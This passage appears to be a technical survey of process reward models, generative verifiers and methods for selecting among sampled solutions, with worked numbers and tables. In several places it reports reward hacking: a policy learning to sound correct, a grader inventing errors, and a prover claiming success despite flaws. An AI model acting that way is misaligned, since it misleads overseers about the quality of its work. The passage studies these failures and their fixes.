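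Even accurate sampled labels measure the success rate of the policy that wrote the continuations, which is often stronger than the policy whose solutions the reward model later scores. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. If the strong policy succeeds from a given step 80% of the time and the weak one 30%, a perfect prediction for the strong policy is 50 percentage points too high for the weak one.

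Qiao and colleagues found such overestimates in experiments on problems with images, and the overestimates were larger on unfamiliar kinds of problem. To correct for this, they train several reward models and give more weight first to those that best fit held-out data, then to those that give lower scores. Overestimating every solution by the same amount would not change the ranking, so the correction matters mainly when the error differs between solutions.

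Long reasoning traces are also hard to score because reasoning models often try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. If a trace makes an error at step 5 and corrects it at step 9, the product and the minimum of accurate step scores will both be low, even though the final argument may be sound. Liu and colleagues describe ReasonFlux, a process reward model for such traces. It scores each step on its quality, its coherence and how well it matches the final response, and it scores the overall strategy separately. Other process reward models for long traces write out their own reasoning before they score a step.

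### From mathematics to code

Programs are harder to score in steps because a half-written program usually can't run. Developers can instead apply a process reward model to the reasoning that a policy writes on the way to the program. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one 72-billion-parameter process reward model on mathematics and another on programming problems, then used each to choose among programs. These are the average success rates over the paper's four code benchmarks:

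| Policy | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained | Code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

Step scoring transferred well, and the mathematics-trained model was better on average for all three policies. Differences in labelling could explain that result, so it doesn't show that mathematics is better training data for judging code. The mathematical data included human labels and was filtered by requiring several language models to agree on each error, while a language model labelled the programming data. The advantage over a majority vote also shrank from 4.6 points for the weakest policy to 1.1 for the reasoning model QwQ.

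The experiment judges only the final program, so it doesn't test whether the reward models can find the faulty step in a program's reasoning. Some benchmarks do test this, such as MR-Ben, which includes code and is mentioned in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the reward models with running generated tests. In work on software patches, tests and a trained model performed about equally well, and combining them worked much better than using either alone.

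For software agents, the correct label for a step is often unclear. Opening the wrong file may waste time or reveal the cause of a bug. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore have to estimate the value of such actions from the eventual outcome, which has the same problems as sampled continuations.

### When step scores are worth their cost

The main argument for process scores is that they show where a solution went wrong. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error, so labeling the whole solution wrong adds little information. It is much more useful to know that the first six steps are right and the seventh is wrong. Process scores can also be applied to unfinished solutions, which search methods need to evaluate. They can also reveal faulty reasoning behind a right answer, which matters when the reasoning is the main purpose, as in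 a proof or a lesson for a student.

The opposing argument is that outcome labels are much cheaper and, with a good checker, more accurate, and that a model can still learn a good deal about steps from them. The 85% agreement that Uesato and colleagues measured is one example. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right, and reports that the verifier's written checks of individual steps also improve. This should work only where wrong steps usually lead to wrong outcomes, an assumption that the ProcessBench results give reason to doubt for the hardest problems. Another method, PRIME, derives step rewards for the policy from outcome labels.

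Training a policy on step scores is riskier than using them to choose among solutions. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models rank solutions better than outcome models but are no better as rewards in reinforcement learning, probably because they are trained on too little data to score the policy's new solutions reliably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model gives higher scores to steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. For the same reason, *VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying on step scores as the main reward.

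Developers can limit this risk by checking the outcome before rewarding the reasoning. Posterior GRPO, a method for code that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so persuasive reasoning gets no reward when the program is broken. However, the step scores then don't help on problems where every attempt fails, which is where an outcome reward is least informative.

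Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback otherwise. Later evidence mostly supports this. On mathematics problems with a short answer, the better process reward models beat a majority vote by 0.1 to 3.1 points in the eight-sample tests above. An outcome model came within half a point of the best of them, so the gain is small for the expense of labelling steps. Proofs in ordinary language have no final answer to compare, so a verifier has to judge the steps.

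## Verifiers that reason in words before they judge

A generative verifier writes out a check of the solution and then gives its verdict, usually "Yes" or "No". In the check it can redo a calculation or test a claim on an example, which a reward model that outputs only a number cannot do. Developers need generative verifiers most for proofs written in ordinary language.

### From a written check to a score

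*Generative Verifiers*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, set out the usual design. The verifier receives a problem x, a solution y and an instruction to check the solution step by step. It writes a check v and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token. Since any one check may contain a mistake, the verifier writes K checks and averages the results:

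score(x, y) = (1/K) × [P(Yes | x, y, v₁) + … + P(Yes | x, y, v_K)]

The paper mostly uses K = 32. With three checks that give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 0.6.

An ordinary outcome reward model computes its score directly from x and y, so running it again gives the same score. A generative verifier samples its checks, so each can reason differently, and using more computation to sample more of them can make the score more accurate. Unlike an ordinary outcome reward model, it is trained to predict the next token of example checks that end in the right verdict, and it keeps the layer that produces words.

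In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution overlooks the word "each" and calculates a total of $8 instead of $16. A score-only model gave this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier recalculated the price and gave it 0.0015.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a language model, wrote the example checks for mathematics. The team showed it a reference solution while it wrote them, because a guessed verdict is right half the time, so keeping only the checks with correct verdicts would not have been enough. They left the reference solution out of the training data.

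A 9-billion-parameter verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised the success rate on the harder MATH benchmark from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 solutions to each problem. On college mathematics questions it reached 56.1%, compared with 53.0% for a score-only model, but on elementary ones the two were almost equal (91.1% and 90.6%). A version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the score-only model or slightly better, so most of the benefit comes from writing out the check before judging.

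### Step-by-step checks from small training sets

A generative verifier that judges every step is a process reward model. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf reasoning models do this job unreliably. Changing a few words of the instruction could shift the F1 score by 3 to 4 points on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

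The verifier ThinkPRM needs only 1,000 training examples, which contain about 8,000 step labels. To create them, a reasoning model wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept the checks that were reasonably short and agreed with the human label on every step. They also trained the same base models to output only step scores, using all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat these models by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

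Much of what the models learn from the 1,000 examples seems to be how to finish a check and state a verdict. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points, so it must have started below 30. The share of unusable outputs also fell sharply for most models. The step labels still mattered. When the team selected examples only by whether the final verdict was right, the verifier was clearly worse, despite almost twice as many examples.

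ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems and 8 points on 86 physics questions. With so few test items, these leads amount to only about nine programs and seven answers. Khalifa and colleagues also describe two weaknesses. ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and once it has judged one step wrong, it is more likely to reject later ones.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier run code as well. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short Python program that tests the step, and reads the program's output before giving a verdict. To label the training data, the team sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and counted a step as correct if the chance after it was at least 0.8 times the chance before it. A language model also judged the steps, and the team discarded every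 solution where the two methods disagreed on any step. This left about half the solutions, or 23,000 examples.

The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench. The last two rows show the score-only models that Alibaba's researchers trained in 2025 on labels made without human annotators and filtered in a similar way.

| Verifier | Training examples | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 23,000 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
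| GenPRM, 7 billion | 23,000 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 23,000 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| "Yes" or "No" without a check, 7 billion | 23,000 | 60.0 | – |
| Score only, 7 billion | about 344,000 | 73.5 | – |
| Score only, 72 billion | about 344,000 | 78.3 | – |

The cleanest comparison is between the two 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, where the one that writes a check before judging scores 15 points higher. With eight checks, the written analysis alone scores 79.3, and adding the code and its output raises this only to 80.5.

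Producing the 23,000 examples took more work than their number suggests, since the team sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and 32 to 128 continuations per step. The examples also depend on a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which wrote the checks and scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, higher than any GenPRM model. The method transfers most of that ability to a smaller verifier.

### Training on known verdicts

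Reinforcement learning can train a verifier using only the correct verdict for each solution, without the good written checks that imitation requires. The verifier samples several checks of the same solution, and each check gets a reward if its verdict is correct. GRPO then makes the rewarded checks more likely.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way to pick the better of two answers. They used 9,000 examples for imitation, then 21,000 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 75.1% to 79.4%.

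The team also compared two styles of checking. One judges answers on many criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and the other solves the task first and then judges the answers against that solution. On tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, reinforcement learning improved the first style only from 70.2% to 71.5%, and the second from 72.8% to 77.7%. A model trained on both styles did best, at 78.7%. Large general models scored much higher on the five benchmarks overall, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 87.2%.

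Rewarding a verifier only for its verdict leaves its reasoning unchecked, so it can reject a wrong solution for an invented reason and still receive the full reward. This matters a great deal if someone will use the criticism to revise the solution, though it may not if a developer needs only the score.

### One model as solver and verifier

Training a policy on mathematics problems produces a large number of solutions that the answer checker has already marked right or wrong. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, use them to train the same model as a verifier. Their method, RL^V, maximises

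J = J_solve + λ J_verify

where J_solve is the usual reinforcement learning objective and J_verify is the log-probability of answering "Yes" to a correct solution and "No" to a wrong one. The weight λ sets how much verification counts. The model learns to verify by imitation, and it gives its answer immediately, without writing a check. It needs no second model in memory and no extra data.

With 512 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RL^V was 4% more accurate on MATH-500 than an ordinarily trained policy that judged its own solutions, but the paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 20% on MATH. The combined model verified solutions about as accurately as a separate verifier trained on the same solutions.

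Whether the two skills interfere depends on the training algorithm. With GRPO, raising λ improved verification accuracy from about 50% (chance level) to about 80%, but reduced solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. Leave-one-out PPO compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide by the spread of the rewards. With it, verification improved just as much, and solving accuracy was highest with λ near 1. The paper does not explain the difference.

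### A grader for prose proofs

All these methods can get their labels from a final answer, at least indirectly. A proof in ordinary language offers no such shortcut.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the most detailed public attempt to train a verifier for such proofs and then use it to train a prover. The DeepSeek team began with 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. A general reasoning model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts graded a sample of them on a three-level scale:

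- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The team then used reinforcement learning to train a grader that lists the problems it finds in a proof and assigns a grade s′. If the output has the required format, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's grade. For a proof the expert graded 0, a grade of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 and a grade of 1 earns nothing.

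This reward has the flaw described above: the grader can give a bad proof the right grade while citing errors that don't exist. Experts therefore also rated the grader's written analyses, and the team used the experts' ratings to train a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. The team then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating and continued training the grader. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. Expert ratings would have been better evidence of improvement, because the grader had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings.

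### Rewarding the prover for honesty

The prover is also a language model, and its main reward is the grade its proof receives. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the grader easily found errors. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof and then an analysis of it in the grader's format, ending with a grade for itself. The reward is

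R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is now the grader's verdict on the proof, s′ is the prover's own grade and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis. If m is 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Grader's verdict | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but it gets a far higher reward for a correct proof. Its best strategy is therefore to look for errors in its proof and fix them before it answers.

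As the prover improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the grader needs new training examples. Grading proofs by hand was slow, so the team automated this. The grader analyses each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports an error, the meta-verifier examines the report several times and decides by majority whether the error is genuine. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a genuine error, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

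In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. A proof is labelled 1 when the grader finds nothing wrong, so any kind of error the grader consistently misses would enter the training data as correct reasoning.

### Solving, criticising and revising

A verifier that explains its verdict can also help improve the solution. Zhao and colleagues took GenPRM's analyses of the steps it had judged wrong, gave them to a policy, and asked for a new solution. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks kept rising over three rounds of revision and rose more than when the policy criticised its own work. The researchers measured accuracy against answer keys, so the measured gain doesn't rely on GenPRM's own verdicts.

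DeepSeekMath-V2 uses two such loops on olympiad problems. In the simpler one, the prover takes its previous proof and self-analysis as input and writes a new version, stopping when it gives its own proof a score of 1 or has made eight attempts. The loop helps because hard proofs often don't fit into one response, and the prover can identify its proof as invalid but have too few tokens left to fix it.

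On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the average grade rose substantially as the team allowed the prover more attempts. The proofs that the prover itself graded highest were also better than average. But the team measured both results with its own grader, and it had trained the prover to get high grades from that grader, so some of the improvement could be skill at scoring well with it.

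The larger loop takes far more computation:

1. The prover writes 64 proofs of a problem, and the model analyses each one 64 times.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report errors.
3. The prover writes a revised proof for each pair, 512 in all, and these join the pool.
4. The process repeats up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

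The first step alone requires 4,096 analyses per problem. A single model does all the writing and checking.

### The competition results

The larger loop produced DeepSeekMath-V2's best-known results:

| Competition | Solved completely | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, the last with minor errors | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

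The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. Mathematical experts graded the proofs, but the paper doesn't name them or say that the competitions' own graders took part. All three contests took place before the model's release in November 2025, so solutions were already public.

The paper's other comparisons vary in how independent the grading was. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, the DeepSeek team's experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs according to the benchmark's guidelines, while the other models' scores came from the benchmark's own paper. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think on the easier half and trailed it on the harder half. On the team's own set of 91 easier problems, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. However, DeepSeek's verifier did all the grading on that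 set, which favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained on that verifier's grades.

The proofs of the fully solved contest problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified the real errors. This is encouraging, but it covers only 24 problems and a specialised grader that used a very large amount of compute. General models' verdicts on university-level proofs have agreed poorly with those of experts.

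### Hard problems and strong solvers

A verifier's accuracy depends on what it has to check. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems, then judged solutions from all 15 models without seeing the reference answers. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, and the team measured their difficulty by how often the models solved them.

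The two kinds of error had different causes. On difficult problems, verifiers mainly reject more correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they catch does not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. A stronger solver mainly leads verifiers to accept more wrong solutions, because its mistakes are harder to spot.

Both effects can be very large. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. It caught 68% of wrong solutions from weak solvers but 17% of those from strong ones. With strong solvers, its Youden's index therefore can't exceed 0.17, even if it accepts every correct solution.

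One reason for the rejections is that a verifier often solves the problem itself as part of the check. If it makes a mistake, it rejects a solution that disagrees with its own. But some of the rejections may be justified. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so rejecting such a solution for a faulty step counts as a false negative. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step.

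How much a stronger verifier helps also depends on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improves steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems. On easy problems extra ability adds little, and on hard ones it helps only beyond a threshold. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard.

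Weak solvers benefit more from verification because their errors are easier to remove. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both models, the gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models shrank by 75.7%. As a policy improves during training, its mistakes become subtler, so a verifier that was good enough at the start has to improve too. This is why the DeepSeek team kept retraining its grader.

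### Nine judges, two votes

How much a majority vote among several verifiers reduces errors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If nine verifiers were each right 80% of the time, the vote would be right 98% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if their mistakes were identical.

Real judges are closer to the second case than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding, the subject of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), that nine frontier models carry about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula shows how much their errors have to overlap for this to happen. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

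n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3.

Repeated checks by a single model probably overlap at least as much, since they share the same weights and training. Averaging 32 of them removes random errors but not an error the model makes every time. DeepSeekMath-V2's larger loop stops early only if a proof passes all 64 checks, which is stricter than a majority vote but still can't catch an error that every check misses. A verifier from another model family might catch it, and Zhou and colleagues mention a study by Lu and colleagues that found checking across families particularly effective.

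## Choosing among samples and guiding search

Once a verifier has scored several solutions to a problem, a system needs a rule for choosing one answer. Suppose the policy writes six solutions in this order:

| Solution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 12 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Verifier's score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The four usual rules choose three different answers:

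| Rule | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Write n solutions, score each one, return the one with the highest score | 20 |
| Majority vote | Write n solutions, group them by final answer, return the answer of the largest group | 12 |
| Weighted vote | Do the same, but add up the scores in each group and return the answer with the highest total | 15 (1.7, against 1.4 for 12) |
| Resampling | Write and score one solution, return it if the score reaches a threshold (here 0.85), otherwise try again | 15, after two solutions |

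Best-of-n selects the solution with the highest score, so a single overrated solution can lead to a wrong choice. Majority voting needs no verifier, but it requires answers that can be compared automatically, so it can't be used for prose proofs and is awkward to use for programs.

With many samples, a majority vote returns the policy's most common answer, so its accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of weighted votes levels off too, and adds informally that the limit is higher if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Meeting that condition doesn't guarantee a better result on a single problem. If 30% of solutions are correct and average a score of 0.5, while 28% share one wrong answer and average 0.6, the plain vote is right and the weighted vote is wrong. In the paper's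 experiments, though, weighted voting consistently did better than plain voting.

### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time. Sixteen samples contain at least one correct solution 97% of the time (1 − 0.8^16), so an oracle would almost always find one. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones is less reliable. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the solutions it accepts are correct (18/26). Drawing more samples produces more accepted solutions but doesn't raise that percentage.

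In general, if the policy's accuracy is π, the verifier's true positive rate T and its false positive rate F, then

accuracy of an accepted solution = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)),

and resampling takes 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)) attempts on average.

| Policy's accuracy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy of an accepted solution | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3.8 |
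| 20% | 45% | 5% | 69% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 96% | 5.3 |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% | 8.6 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% | 36 |

The ceiling depends only on the policy's accuracy and the ratio of T to F, so halving both rates leaves it unchanged but doubles the number of attempts needed on average. If F is zero, there is no ceiling, and false negatives only add attempts. This is the case for a proof checker with a correct formal statement.

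The ceiling applies to a system that returns a single accepted solution. When answers can be compared with each other, a vote among the accepted solutions can exceed it. In the first row, 69% of accepted solutions share the right answer, so with enough samples that answer is practically certain to win. In the fourth row only 16% do, so the vote succeeds only if the wrong solutions give different answers from each other.

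*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported encouraging results for repeated sampling. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software benchmark, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% when at least one of 250 attempts had to succeed. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the same tests were used to select patches and to score them, so they acted as an oracle, and selection errors could not limit the result. In domains without an automatic checker, selection by majority vote or reward model stopped improving after several hundred samples.

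In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier. They let models resample until a program passed those tests, then measured its correctness with the much larger EvalPlus suites. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try. The size of this effect is uncertain, since Zhang's later check of MBPP found that only about half of such failures among accepted programs were real errors.

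Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −r. An accepted program that is correct with probability p is then worth p − r(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds r/(1 + r). For r = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the verifier in the first row of the table would do more harm than good. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even ignoring the cost of computation, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

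Solutions accepted on later attempts are also less likely to be correct, because the problems that remain are mostly hard. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and the verifier again accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Of the solutions accepted on the first attempt, 76% are correct. By the fifth attempt, the verifier has already accepted a solution for most of the easy problems, and only 38% of newly accepted solutions are correct.

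### Why cheap measurements do not predict the ceiling

Many verifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that this curve and the policy's accuracy fully determine how best-of-n and resampling perform on a given problem.

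The ceiling depends on the start of the curve, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. If s is the slope there, meaning how many times likelier a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a top score, the limit is sπ / (sπ + 1 − π). Results with few samples depend on other parts of the curve. For best-of-2 the accuracy is

π² + 2π(1 − π)A,

where A is the area under the curve, or the chance that the verifier ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

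Verifiers that perform equally well in best-of-2 can perform very differently with more samples. For example, one verifier might accept 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, while another accepts 80% of correct solutions and no wrong ones. Both have a Youden's index of 0.8 and an A of 0.9, so a policy with 20% accuracy reaches 32.8% in best-of-2 with either. With 16 samples, it reaches 69% with the first and 94% with the second. With still more samples, accuracy stays near 69% with the first and approaches 100% with the second.

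Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. A small Qwen3 model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, and two larger ones, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, scored them. The two verifiers were equally useful at low compute, but the difference between them became noticeable as the number of samples grew.

They also prove that resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Resampling stops as soon as it has a good solution, so it draws more samples only when the early ones are bad. The advantage disappears with many samples, since both methods approach the same accuracy. Resampling is also awkward in practice, because the attempts have to run one after another and their number varies.

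Prediction is more feasible with assumptions about the verifier's errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) fitted a model of those errors to a pilot of 32 samples and predicted the accuracy of selecting from up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier, its predictions were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, against 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same pilot. The advantage was much smaller with real programming tests (2.1 points against 2.8). The power law was better for picking the highest-scoring software patch, where the top of the score range matters most (1.6 points against 3.3).

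### When more samples make the result worse

If a yes-or-no verifier has fixed error rates, extra samples eventually stop helping on a given problem but do no harm. With a continuous score, they can make results worse, because best-of-n selects for high scores, and the highest may go to wrong solutions.

Suppose a verifier ranks every correct solution above ordinary wrong ones, but 1% of wrong solutions are so persuasive that they score above everything else. For a policy with 20% accuracy, those make up 0.8% of all samples. Best-of-n succeeds if the sample contains a correct solution and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability 0.992^n − 0.792^n:

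| Samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 57% | 86% | 45% | 2% |

A verifier that accepted both the correct and the persuasive solutions without ranking them would level off at 96%, so the fall comes entirely from the ranking.

Optimising a proxy score harder can lower the true quality that the proxy is meant to measure. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, trace this finding to 2023 work by Gao and colleagues on reward model overoptimisation. With the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021, results got worse beyond about 400 samples. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when solutions are either right or wrong, this decline can happen only if the ROC curve is not concave. This is the case, for example, when wrong solutions make up a larger share of those with the very highest scores than of those scored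 just below.

One way to limit the damage is to choose n using problems with known answers and generate no more than n solutions. Another is to use agreement as well as the score. Hariri and colleagues describe a method called Majority-of-the-Bests, which draws many random samples from the pool of solutions, takes the best-scoring solution in each, and returns the most frequent winner. This limits the effect of a single overrated solution, because it can win only in the samples that contain it.

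### Searching with step scores

Best-of-n generates every solution in full, including those that go wrong in the second line. A process reward model can score unfinished solutions, so a search program can devote its computation to the promising ones.

Beam search is the simplest version:

1. Have the policy write several possible first steps, and keep the K with the highest scores.
2. Write M possible next steps for each of the K unfinished solutions.
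3. Score all K × M extensions and keep the best K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are finished, then choose one by its score or by a vote.

Best-first search instead always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score, wherever it is in the tree. Monte Carlo tree search also gives neglected branches a chance. In a standard version it picks the next step with the highest value of

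Q + c √(ln N / m),

where Q is the average result so far of continuing from that step, m is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the point where the choice arises, and c sets the appetite for exploration. With c = 0.5, a step with an average of 0.6 after 20 tries gets 0.80, and one with an average of 0.5 after only 2 tries gets 1.12. The search tries the second one next.

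All these methods depend on scores being right early. If a search drops every unfinished solution that could have led to a correct one, later computation cannot recover them. Even a small risk accumulates over repeated pruning. If the only promising unfinished solution has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Hariri and colleagues point out that pruning is safe only when a failed check proves that every continuation must fail, which learned scores generally cannot guarantee. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies backtracking as a way to keep seemingly harmless score errors from growing into complete failures during generation.

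*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. Guided search outperformed repeated sampling when there were few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and eventually it performed worse. This happened with both process reward models and models that predict the final outcome from an unfinished solution. The paper attributes the decline to verifiers that misrank solutions and prune valid paths.

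In the best-known early study of these trade-offs, Snell and colleagues (2024) compared search guided by step scores with letting the model revise its own answers. Problem difficulty was the key factor, and adjusting the method and budget to each problem could beat a fixed number of samples. Extra computation does little for easy problems, which the policy solves anyway, or for problems so hard that it almost never solves them. Snell and colleagues also claim that using computation well at test time can be more effective than enlarging the model.

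Models that reason at length do part of this work themselves, since they often correct their own mistakes within a single response. A search that prunes at the first low score would discard solutions that the model was about to correct. Choosing among finished solutions avoids this problem but may help these models less. In the programming experiment with process reward models, their lead over majority voting was smallest for the reasoning model QwQ.

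### Voting or checking at equal compute

Papers on generative verifiers usually compare best-of-n with a majority vote over the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, include it. If the same model writes S solutions and checks each of them V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

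S(1 + λV).

The trained verifiers write checks up to twice as long as a solution, so λ, the ratio of check length to solution length, is 2. At that ratio, writing 8 solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much compute as writing 520 solutions and voting.

With the number of solutions held equal, the verifier looked efficient, as it matched voting with a quarter of the solutions. At equal compute, voting was better up to a fairly large budget:

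| Policy and verifier | Problems | Compute to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, only prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, only prompted | GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 2.5% | 256× |
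| QwQ-32B, only prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The smaller gains are uncertain because the tests are small. The GPQA test used 64 questions, so a gain of 2.5% is between one and two questions, and AIME, a competition for strong school students, has only 30 problems a year. The gains on harder problems are more convincing. On the hardest level of MATH, checking improved the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting.

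Using a verifier works better than voting at large budgets mainly because voting stops improving. Its accuracy stopped rising at around 128 solutions, and more samples don't help when the most common answer to a problem is wrong. A verifier can pick out a right answer even if it appears only once.

Singhi and colleagues found that a verifier trained for the task needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that an untrained one needed to reach the same accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they also found that the best number of solutions grew as the 0.57th power of the compute budget, and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39th power. With 16 times the compute, that means about five times as many solutions and three times as many checks of each.
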